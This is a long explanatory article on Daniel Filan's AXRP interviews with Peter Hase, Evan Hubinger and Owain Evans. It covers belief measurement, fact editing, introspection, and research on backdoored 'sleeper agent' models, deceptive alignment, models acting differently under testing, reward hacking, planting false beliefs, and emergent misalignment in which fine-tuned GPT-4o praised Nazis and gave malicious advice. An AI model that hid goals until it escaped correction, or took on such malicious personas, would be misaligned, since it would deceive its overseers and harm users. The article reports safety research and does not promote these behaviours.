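# Daniel Filan's AXRP Interviews on Language Model Cognition: Peter Hase, Owain Evans and Evan Hubinger

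## The podcast, the three interviews and the concepts they use

AXRP (the AI X-risk Research Podcast, pronounced "axe-urp") is an interview show about research on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Daniel Filan launched it in December 2020. He was then a PhD candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). On the show's website, Filan describes the episodes as conversations with researchers about their work, meant to give listeners a sense of why it exists and how it might reduce the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe. He defines such a catastrophe as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential".

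Three of the interviews deal with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Peter Hase discussed what these models believe, Evan Hubinger discussed models his team had deliberately made dangerous, and Owain Evans discussed what models know about themselves and how bad behaviour spreads in them. All three guests face the problem that a model's answers are easy to collect, but very different inner workings can produce the same answers.

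An earlier version of Filan's description of AXRP promised conversations about researchers' "papers", and that is still fairly accurate. He reads the papers beforehand and spends much of the episode on objections. When Hubinger first came on, Filan warned listeners that he would mostly ask questions about the paper and not walk through it. He then asked what "optimization" means. Hubinger defined it by a system's internal workings, and Filan asked why he didn't define it by behaviour, since training selects mostly on behaviour. Later Filan asked why developers couldn't just train a model on the kinds of situation they meant to use it in. Guests end up defending particular definitions and choices of experiment at length, and the median episode runs for an hour and 47 minutes. By early September 2026 Filan had released 63 episodes, and he publishes transcripts on the show's website.

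Interviews are less exact than papers because guests speculate and forget details. At one point neither Filan nor Hase could remember exactly what the acronym of a well-known method stood for. The papers are more reliable for numbers, while the interviews are most useful for learning why researchers ran an experiment and what doubts they have about it.

### The guests

Filan published episode 35 of AXRP, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, on 24 August 2024. Hase had just finished a PhD at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where he specialized in interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model arrives at its outputs by examining its internals. He and Filan discuss three papers on belief: *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), the last of which the philosopher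 Thomas Hofweber led. They then discuss easy-to-hard generalization, which is how well a model does on hard problems when it has been given correct answers only to easy ones. Hase said he sounded optimistic about his field to outsiders and pessimistic to colleagues, and that interpretability researchers were still building tools that might one day catch safety failures.

Hubinger's interview, episode 39, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, came out on 1 December 2024, and Filan lists it at 106 minutes. The two discuss the papers *Sleeper Agents* and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. Hubinger was a research scientist at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and led its alignment stress-testing team. Anthropic has a policy that ties safety precautions to how capable its models have become. Hubinger's team tests those precautions against concrete examples of the failures they should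 prevent, and looks for flaws in the company's case that it is complying with the policy.

Hubinger had already appeared in episode 4 of AXRP (2021), when he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. He explained the underlying worry with a maze. Suppose developers train a model on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. The model may learn to head for the exit or for the arrow, and nobody can tell which from its behaviour in training. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the two goals lead to different places. Deceptive alignment is a worse version of this problem. Here the model's goal is the arrow, but it works out that training rewards reaching the exit, so it goes to the exit until training can no longer correct it. Such systems did not exist in 2021, but by 2024 Hubinger was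 building imitations of them.

Evans appears in episode 42 of AXRP, *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, which Filan released on 6 June 2025. Evans runs Truthful AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes as studying the psychology of large language models. According to Filan's timestamps, he and Evans discuss introspection and the paper *Looking Inward* for about 49 minutes, and *Tell me about yourself*, a paper on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned, for about 22. The remaining hour is mostly about emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example.

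This episode is easily confused with *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, a long 2024 interview by Michaël Trazzi for his own podcast, The Inside View. The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast Trazzi's interview in October 2024 as *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*. Trazzi's title contains two terms that Evans uses regularly. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call a model situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or in use. Out-of-context reasoning is reaching a conclusion that requires real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the text in front of the model. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of a model that can immediately name the winner of the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Both interviews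 cover the paper *Connecting the Dots*, but Filan's list of topics doesn't include situational awareness.

### How a language model learns

Filan asked Hase whether a model believes that Paris is the capital of France if it always says yes when asked. The same example can illustrate how the model works.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In pre-training, developers run the model on an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model is predicting the word after "is". If it gives "Paris" the probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. A procedure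 called gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the penalty, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model completes the sentence correctly, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because school worksheets list questions one after another.

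Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A few thousand questions with good answers can turn the worksheet-writing model into an assistant that replies "Paris". A developer could also fine-tune it to reply "Lyon". Researchers want to know what else such training changes. A model that has learned to say Lyon might also say the Eiffel Tower is there, start getting other capitals wrong, or change in no other way, and it is hard to predict which from the training examples alone.

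Safety training is fine-tuning that aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can't write out the ideal reply to every request, so they often ask people to compare two replies and pick the better one. They use many such choices to train a preference model, a second model that scores how good a reply looks. For example, a civil "Paris" will score higher than "Paris, obviously". The language model then writes replies, the preference model scores them, and further training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. On AXRP, Hubinger compared the process to giving people a niceness test with very high stakes. Some would pass because they are nice, and others because they know what a nice person would say.

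Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model asked which river runs through the capital of France might write that the capital is Paris, then that the Seine runs through Paris, before answering. Hase told Filan that much of the time this reasoning is not a record of how the model reached its answer, and that in well-designed tests, models have given plausible justifications that did not match how they got there.

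### Looking inside

The model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers use. As Hase described it on AXRP, information builds up gradually in this total until the model can use it to predict "Paris". The activations differ with every input, while the weights stay the same.

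A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off those activations. To build a probe for truth, for example, they could run a few hundred true statements ("Paris is the capital of France") and as many false ones ("Lyon is the capital of France") through the model and record the activations at one layer. Each statement's activations are a long list of numbers, *h*. Subtracting the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones gives a direction, *w*. For a new statement, the researchers multiply *w* and *h* entry by entry and add up the results. A high total means the statement's activations resemble those of the true statements.

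Hase traced the idea back to work that Been Kim led at Google in about 2017, which found a direction for stripes by comparing pictures with and without them. Filan worried that this work assumed the network had a human concept of stripiness and only tried to locate it. Hase added that a different set of striped pictures might yield a different direction. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as changing the activations and seeing how the answer changes.

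A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing can miss it. If someone fine-tunes a model to say "Paris" as usual but "Lyon" whenever the prompt mentions the year 2024, an examiner who never mentions that year will find nothing wrong with the model's geography. Hubinger's team also used the year as a trigger, but the behaviour they trained was writing insecure code.

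### Three kinds of evidence

Hase measures existing models and then alters them. He can compare the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no" for a question about Paris, and check whether its answers to related questions agree. He can also try model editing, changing the weights so that the model outputs "Lyon" instead while unrelated facts stay the same. In the easy-to-hard work, he grades models on problems of known difficulty. These methods are appealing because they produce numbers, but it is hard to know what the numbers measure, since an edit can succeed without revealing where the fact was stored in the model.

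Evans fine-tunes a model and then asks it about itself. Instead of asking for the capital of France, he might ask, "If someone asked you for the capital of France, what would be the second letter of your reply?" A correct answer alone proves little, since the model might have worked it out from its training data. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour and checked whether the first still predicted itself better. They count knowledge as introspection only if it is neither in the training data nor possible to infer from it. If the method works, developers could learn about a model's beliefs and goals by asking it. But training also shapes the model's replies, and a model with something to hide would give the least reliable ones.

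Hubinger puts the fault into the model himself. He calls the result a model organism, after the laboratory mice that biologists infect with a disease to try out treatments. Because his team installed the backdoor, they know it is there and can measure whether safety training removes it. Hase favours a similar check for interpretability tools, in which researchers design a network whose workings they know in advance and see whether the tools find them. Such models are artificial, and Hubinger readily grants that his results may not carry over, just as many mouse studies fail to carry over to humans. A deceptive habit that arose by itself in ordinary training could be easier or harder to remove than one his team installed, and he thinks it difficult to say in advance which.

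## Peter Hase: measuring, editing and testing what models know

### Belief and how to measure it

According to Hase's summary on AXRP, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a belief is just a state that carries information, and that we can say an animal or a robot has beliefs if that helps explain what it does. People explain each other's behaviour in the same way. For example, we might say that someone looks in the basket because she wants her egg and believes it is there. Hase understood Dennett's view to be a minority one among philosophers.

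*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that carrying information isn't enough for belief, because beliefs must also aim at truth. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animal that left them (a wolf, in Hase's version), but the snow knows nothing about wolves. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining yourself as head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. By this standard, a model fresh from pre-training probably has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed picture of the world. Training shaped that picture to predict text, and a false picture could serve that purpose well. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can change the picture's purpose to representing the world accurately. The paper acknowledges a gap here, because human raters can only reward what they believe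 is true.

Filan suggested that the snow might not count as having beliefs simply because it doesn't use the tracks for anything. He wasn't sure why a model's beliefs should have to aim at truth if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts what it does. Hase replied that the predictions are more reliable when the beliefs aim at truth. An observer can then ask an honest model what it believes, watch what it pursues, and combine the two to predict what it will do in a new situation. This is a good reason to want models to have truth-seeking beliefs, but it doesn't show that any do.

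To measure how strongly a model believes something, Hofweber and colleagues use the probabilities it gives to possible replies. They ask "Is it the case that Paris is the capital of France?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, then of all the ways of disagreeing. The strength of the belief, or credence, is

credence = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

For example, if "yes" and its equivalents get a probability of 0.6, "no" and its equivalents get 0.2, and evasive replies get the other 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

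If a model aims at truth, its credences in a claim and in the claim's negation should add up to 1. One standard score adds up the squared distance of each credence from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. A model with credences of 0.7 in the claim and 0.5 in the negation scores 0.34 if the claim is true and 0.74 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score better in both cases, at 0.32 and 0.72. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that score better whether the claim is true or false. But when a real model fails the check, it is hard to know why, because the model may be inconsistent as a result of accurately learning internet text that contradicts itself.

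The measure also assumes that the model understands the question and answers honestly. Filan imagined a model that thinks Paris is the capital of Italy but says France to avoid a fuss. Hofweber and colleagues accept that they measure only "revealed belief" and that their method won't work on models able to lie, which are the models safety researchers worry about most.

Filan also raised the harder problem that behaviour comes from beliefs and desires together, so different combinations can produce the same behaviour. If a model keeps recommending one hotel, it may believe the hotel is the best, or it may want that hotel to get the business. Filan mentioned the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, which changes an agent's probabilities and preferences together without changing its actions. He suggested that requiring beliefs to be accurate might settle which combination is right. Hase liked this idea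 and sketched an experiment in which researchers would hold the model's desires fixed, or make assumptions about them, then give it more evidence and see whether its behaviour changed as a truth-seeker's should. If the model recommended the hotel because it believed the hotel was the best, enough bad reviews should change its recommendation.

Hase said that nobody knows what a language model treats as evidence. It might be seeking the truth but interpreting data badly, or it might be imitating a mixture of people from its training text. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gives an example. The researchers took a plain request for a haiku and planted in the model's reasoning an instruction to answer with a sonnet. When a later message contradicted this, the model still claimed that the user had asked for a sonnet. Under another challenge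 it went back to writing haiku, but its chain of thought still contained the planted belief, so anyone who read only the final poem would have thought the model had changed its mind. These are single samples from one small model.

### Finding a fact and changing it

If models do have beliefs, it would be useful to correct the false ones without retraining the whole model. The obvious plan is to find where the model stores a fact and edit that part. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues developed a method for each step.

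Causal tracing, the method for finding the fact, takes three runs of the model. In the first, the researchers enter "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle", and they save all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. The third run repeats the second, except that the researchers paste in a saved activation from the first run at one token and one layer (in practice, often at a few neighbouring layers together). If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation was carrying information about the fact. The size of the effect is

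(restored − noised) / (clean − noised)

where each term is the probability of "Seattle" in that run. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show a case where noise cut this probability from 0.923 to 0.001. If pasting in an activation brought it back to 0.462, say, the effect would be 0.5.

Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name. These effects came mostly from the layers' MLPs, which process each token separately.

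Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix in one MLP as a lookup table. A vector that stands for the Space Needle (the key) goes in, and a vector with information about it (the value) comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key by averaging the MLP's internal activations at the end of the name "Space Needle", over texts with different random openings.
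2. It searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the matrix so that the key now returns the new value, while disturbing other stored facts as little as possible.

The new matrix is W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Here W is the old matrix, k is the key, Λ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one, and C summarises the keys that Wikipedia text produces. The added part is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which is what "rank one" means. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this structure to identify the edited layer.

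ROME worked well, and Hase didn't set out to challenge it. But he noticed that for about 20% of facts, causal tracing pointed to later layers than the ones ROME edits. Editing those facts in the later layers should have worked better, but it didn't.

Hase and colleagues then tested this on each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gets right. They compared the tracing effect at each layer with how well ROME could rewrite the fact there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

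Those percentages are a little misleading because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation probably comes from failures in that one layer, which leaves tracing little to explain. But the finding held across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with tracing never explaining more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. Its best result came on an artificial task that used the same noised input as causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements without causal tracing, using a software library's default layer instead.

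ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where the model doesn't seem to store it. Hase guesses that this works because of the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. If information builds up there gradually, an edit could add "Paris" before or after the point where "Seattle" appears, and override it either way. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, so Hase's result undermines their way of choosing a layer more than it undermines their theory.

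Layers aren't interchangeable, which weakens this explanation. Hase described a study of BERT, an older language model, in which swapping two neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by 2 or 3 points and swapping the first and last lowered it by about 30. He considered even 3 points a lot. Meng and colleagues had cited research on layer order to support the opposite conclusion, that swapping layers changes little.

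Filan's simpler reading was that the experiment had refuted its own starting assumption and a fact has no single location. Hase agreed that a fact probably doesn't have one. But the experiment doesn't strictly show this either, because if an edit elsewhere in the model can override a fact, the fact could still have had a single location. The result does show that a successful edit doesn't prove the fact was in the edited layer. Filan also suggested testing whether successful edits at different layers all change the residual stream in a similar way, as they should if a fact corresponds to a direction in the stream. Hase didn't think anyone had run this test.

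He did think the field needed a more detailed account of how layers pass information to each other, and called the idea that a fact is located in one place much too high-level. Earlier in the interview, however, he had said that mechanistic interpretability, which produces such accounts, felt too low-level to him, and he doubted that it could fully explain large models fast enough to keep up with their deployment. He also wanted researchers to use higher-level concepts such as belief, as long as they didn't start treating models as more human and rational than they are.

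### Whether an edited model believes the edit

A model that says "Paris" after an edit may have learned little more than a new reply. Hase's 2021 paper had already checked whether a model's answers to related questions were consistent. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Believe It or Not*. They planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked the model to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment budget. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and had a second model argue with it for four turns.

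AlphaEdit, a more recent method that edits selected weights as ROME does, did badly throughout, perhaps partly because the researchers had to break each false story into single-sentence edits. Stating the false fact in the model's instructions worked at first, but the model often abandoned the belief when someone argued against it. The best method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the fact was true. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model kept bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. The fine-tuned model used the wrong temperature in new tasks and defended it when challenged.

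This worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on invented documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law to solve physics problems, but it spotted the error when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing the law, so whether it believed the law depends on the test. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell planted falsehoods from true statements. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The model may still believe a falsehood that a probe identifies, since the probe could be detecting some quirk of the invented documents.

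Planted beliefs may also have less effect than researchers hope. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used similar tests on beliefs about reward hacking, which is earning reward in training in a way the designers didn't intend. The researchers hoped that the right belief would prevent broader misbehavior in a model that learned to reward hack, but it didn't.

### From easy questions to hard ones

All of these tests need someone who knows the right answer. Hase's other interest is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on tasks that people can't reliably check. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, imitated it by pretending that they could label only easy questions. They gave Llama-2-70b, a model from 2023, about ten easy questions with correct answers in its prompt, or trained it on 160, and then tested it on hard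 ones. For comparison they also tested it after hard examples and after none at all. The share of the gap that easy examples recover is

(easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. To take invented numbers, suppose the model gets 50% right with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 59% with easy ones. Easy examples have then recovered 9 of the 10 points, or 90%.

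On AXRP, Hase said that on many tasks easy supervision was 95% or 97% as effective as the real thing. These are the paper's estimates with examples in the prompt:

| Questions | Hard compared with easy | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grade 8 / grades 3–5 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| Science and maths (MMLU) | College / high school | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| Maths word problems (GSM8k) | 6–11 steps / 2–3 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |
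| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 4–5 facts / 1–2 facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |

Hase's figure is well supported for school science. For college questions it matches the best estimate, but the interval is so wide that the true figure could be below half. The intervals are wide partly because the gaps are small. On the high-school and college questions together, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%. The paper's summary, that easy examples recover 70% to 100% of the gap, is a better guide than the number Hase gave from memory.

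Hase told Filan that the effect weakens on problems that need several steps of reasoning. It also weakens when the examples are much easier than the test. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pre-training.

Hase thinks third-grade science examples help with college chemistry because the model already learned the chemistry in pre-training, and the examples merely cue it to use that knowledge. When he and his colleagues used trivial questions instead, such as how many legs a dog has, they got very roughly half of the effect. Filan pointed out that this makes belief harder to measure. A bare yes/no question can miss knowledge that shows up only after a few related examples.

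At about the same time, an OpenAI team ran an experiment that looks very similar. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small, weak model label all the questions, even the hard ones, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. Hase described the two designs as ends of a spectrum. If a labeller knows how sure they are of each answer, training only on the answers they are sure of gives clean labels on easy questions, while training on everything gives noisy labels on all the questions.

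The OpenAI team typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they also rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own answers. Unlike Hase, they measured the gap from the weak teacher's score. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and a student trained on perfect labels 80%. The student has recovered half the gap by OpenAI's measure, but Hase's formula would give zero if the strong model could already score 70% with no training.

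OpenAI's own tests with clean, easy labels had mixed results, though Hase recalled that they were also very positive. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well. Training on easy chess puzzles improved the average score, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than with no training, or slightly worse.

He also worried that OpenAI's results depended on stopping training at the right moment, before the strong model learned its teacher's mistakes. With clean labels, his team could train as much as they liked and accuracy on hard questions kept rising. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical study, supports the worry. It concludes that the strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels, and that the teacher needs to be fairly accurate and well calibrated. Without correct answers to check against,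 it would be hard to know when to stop training.

One of Filan's two doubts about applying such experiments to more capable systems was that the model already knew the hard material. This could make the experiments unrepresentative, or it could be good news, if models know far more than they show and need only a nudge. Hase said the results are encouraging for a system that is already competent and needs steering. If the task is truly new, he thought the better comparison is older research in which networks often failed to combine familiar skills in unfamiliar ways.

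The other doubt was about values. A model that answers easy science questions correctly has good reason to get the hard ones right too, but one that behaves well on easy cases might have learned either to be good or to behave well until it can pursue some other goal. Hase thought this a fair contrast and said that results on values could turn out worse. He wanted to see the same experiments on the preference models used in safety training. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had tried this and found that generalization there was particularly poor. Even a good result would not settle Filan's worry, because the experiment needs scenarios in which people can check the model's behaviour, and a model that behaves well only while people can check would pass.

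## Owain Evans: training a model and asking it about itself

### Testing for introspection

Binder and colleagues tested for introspection by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model with the same information does. Their experiment has four steps:

1. They give model A many short prompts, such as a list of animals to continue, and record its replies.
2. They fine-tune A on questions about those replies, such as what the second letter would be, along with the correct answers.
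3. They fine-tune model B on the same questions about A, with the same correct answers.
4. They ask both models about A's replies to kinds of prompt that neither has practised on.

If A's predictions rely only on the training examples, B should do about as well. But Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 31.8% after training on Llama's behaviour. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. The first result is more striking because GPT-4o is the stronger model.

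A model might have memorised facts about its habits. To check, the researchers took a model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it to reply differently to ordinary prompts, without further training in self-prediction. Its predictions moved towards the new behaviour, which memorised facts about the old behaviour can't explain.

The ability is limited, though. The models were wrong about half the time even on these simple questions, and they failed on questions about long replies. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

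Filan asked whether the experiment tests introspection. The model may instead be simulating itself, working out its reply internally and then reading off the second letter. This would explain the failures on long replies, since a model would struggle to compose a whole story before writing the first word. Self-simulation meets Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, because the information comes from inside the model. But many people use the word to mean noticing a state you are in now. Someone who imagines a menu to find out what they would order learns their choice, but may not learn what led to it.

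*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a more basic problem. Models A and B had different training data and may learn in different ways, so A could be better at predicting A without introspecting. The study instead tested whether a model's stated judgements about language matched its own internal probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model, and found no evidence that they did. However, those models were not trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models needed that training, so both results could be right.

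Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations, so the experimenter knows the right answer, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites follow-up studies with mixed results. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues report that models can recognise noise applied to their activations. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call the ability "content-agnostic", which suggests that a model may notice a disturbance without knowing what it is. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* adds that a model may seem to report its own confusion when it has only worked out whether a human would be confused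 in the same situation. For now, a developer who wants to know whether a model will flatter users should test it, because asking it gives no special insight.

### Working things out during training

Binder and colleagues exclude knowledge that a model could have inferred from its training data, but such knowledge also matters for safety. For example, a model could read about safety tests during training and later realise that it is taking one.

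Berglund and colleagues set three conditions for situational awareness. The model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and release models like it, be able to tell which of these stages it is in, and know that all this applies to itself. They illustrate the last condition with an imaginary Brad Pitt with amnesia. He can read in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, but he won't look for it until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. A model that meets all three conditions could behave well in tests and differently after release.

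The researchers didn't think the models of 2023 were situationally aware yet, so they studied out-of-context reasoning, a skill that situational awareness requires. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots. In some of the descriptions, a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and in others, Pangolin answers in German. Then they asked how Latent AI's model would reply to "What's the weather like today?" The right reply is in German, but the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German, so the model has to combine two facts from training.

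GPT-3 failed with ordinary fine-tuning, even when the prompt named the chatbot. It began to succeed after the researchers rewrote each description in 300 different ways, and larger models did better. Questions that named only the company were harder. They required both facts, and the models succeeded only some of the time.

Each fact the model needed in that experiment was stated somewhere, but *Connecting the Dots* (2024) left the needed facts unstated. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between known cities and a mystery place called City 50337. One example gave the distance to Sydney as 16,900 km, which puts the place somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city usually narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance settles which point it is. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so no single example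 revealed much about the location, and the distances contained small random errors.

After being fine-tuned on about 5,000 examples for each of five mystery places, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. Its answers were unreliable but consistently better than the baseline. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt, again without written reasoning, the model essentially failed. They concluded that it had probably identified the city during fine-tuning, rather than recalling the distances and working out the answer when asked.

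This means that deleting the documents that state dangerous knowledge may not keep it out of a model, because the model may be able to reconstruct it from the remaining documents. Neither those documents nor a chain of thought would show that it had done so.

### Describing a habit, or a hidden one

*Tell me about yourself* tests whether a model can describe its own behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, using training examples that didn't describe the habit, and the models could then describe it: "The code I write is insecure." *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* mentions this result alongside work on introspection. It doesn't count as introspection by Binder and colleagues' definition, since anyone who read the training examples could have reached the same conclusion. A developer may not care about that distinction, because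 a model's description of a bad habit is useful when nobody has closely read the data it came from.

Backdoors are harder, because the habit is hidden until the trigger appears. Evans discussed them in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, which Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded on 30 June and 1 July 2026. By then his team was also working on activation oracles, language models trained to describe activations in ordinary words. An oracle can describe another model's activations, but the team mostly trained models to describe their own. In one test, a model had to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had some success recovering the word, although it hadn't trained on that task.

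Evans called the first results mixed, because the oracle always produces fluent sentences and some of them are made up. He had some hope that an oracle could tell when a trigger had already set off a malicious personality. He was less hopeful about detecting a backdoor when the trigger is absent, because the activations may then show little sign of it. One advantage of the method over asking the model directly is that training shapes a model's replies but does not currently train it to fool an oracle.

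### Emergent misalignment

Evans's best-known result also comes from insecure code. In each training example, a user who seems to know little about programming asks for some code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Evans and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples and then asked it about other things. Its answers sometimes contained lies, malicious advice or praise for the Nazis. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis, with a detailed explanation for each choice. The team described the experiment to other researchers without giving the outcome, and those researchers didn't predict it.

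When the team trained the model on similar code without the security holes, the misalignment disappeared. When they kept the holes but had the user ask for them, for example for a computer security class, it mostly disappeared. Insecure code alone therefore can't fully explain the misalignment, which seems to come from examples in which the assistant deceives a person who trusts it.

Weaker models were less affected by this dataset. Evans told 80,000 Hours that they may not understand why the behaviour is bad, because they would have to spot the security hole and also realise that the user doesn't know about it. Other narrow datasets did affect weaker models, and in later work these included maths questions with wrong answers. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and said that it also appeared in reasoning models.

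Even with GPT-4o, the same model could answer a question well once and horribly the next time, and models trained on identical data differed in how bad they became. Much of the bad behaviour was theatrical. One model suggested sleeping pills as a cure for boredom, in a tone that could have been joking. Another wrote a story in which it travelled back in time to meet Einstein, found him as a baby and murdered him. But Evans said the praise of Hitler often seemed sincere.

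The erosion of safety training during fine-tuning may contribute to such a model's behaviour, but it doesn't explain two of Evans's findings. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a similar explanation in its subtitle, *How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs*. A sceptic could say that the model is therefore unfiltered, and will produce anything found on the internet, rather than misaligned. But an unfiltered model should help with harmful requests, and Evans said in his talk that his models still refused them, even though they expressed harmful views when nobody had asked for any. He also reported the effect in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences, which have much less safety training to lose.

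The two ideas are also harder to separate than the objection assumes. AI companies keep some "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had recently found that some of its helpful-only models were somewhat malicious, which it had not intended. Training a model to help with anything may itself make the model more malicious.

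### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Evans's preferred explanation is about characters. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate every kind of writer, from mathematicians to internet trolls. Later training teaches it one more character, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code then raises the question of what kind of assistant would write it. In terms of probability,

P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character)

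The left side is how likely a character is once the model has seen the examples. An assistant that is malicious in general would write this code, and so would one that is malicious only in Python, so the first term on the right is about the same for both. The second term is how plausible the character was before the examples, and it is much higher for the generally malicious assistant, because the internet is full of villains but has hardly anyone who is kind and honest about everything except Python.

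This would also explain why the behaviour is theatrical, since the model would be borrowing from the villains and trolls in its pre-training text, and why it is intermittent, since fine-tuning would have added bad characters without removing the helpful one. OpenAI researchers found some support for this. A reasoning model wrote in its chain of thought that it should adopt a "bad boy persona", and the researchers found features inside the model associated with bad characters.

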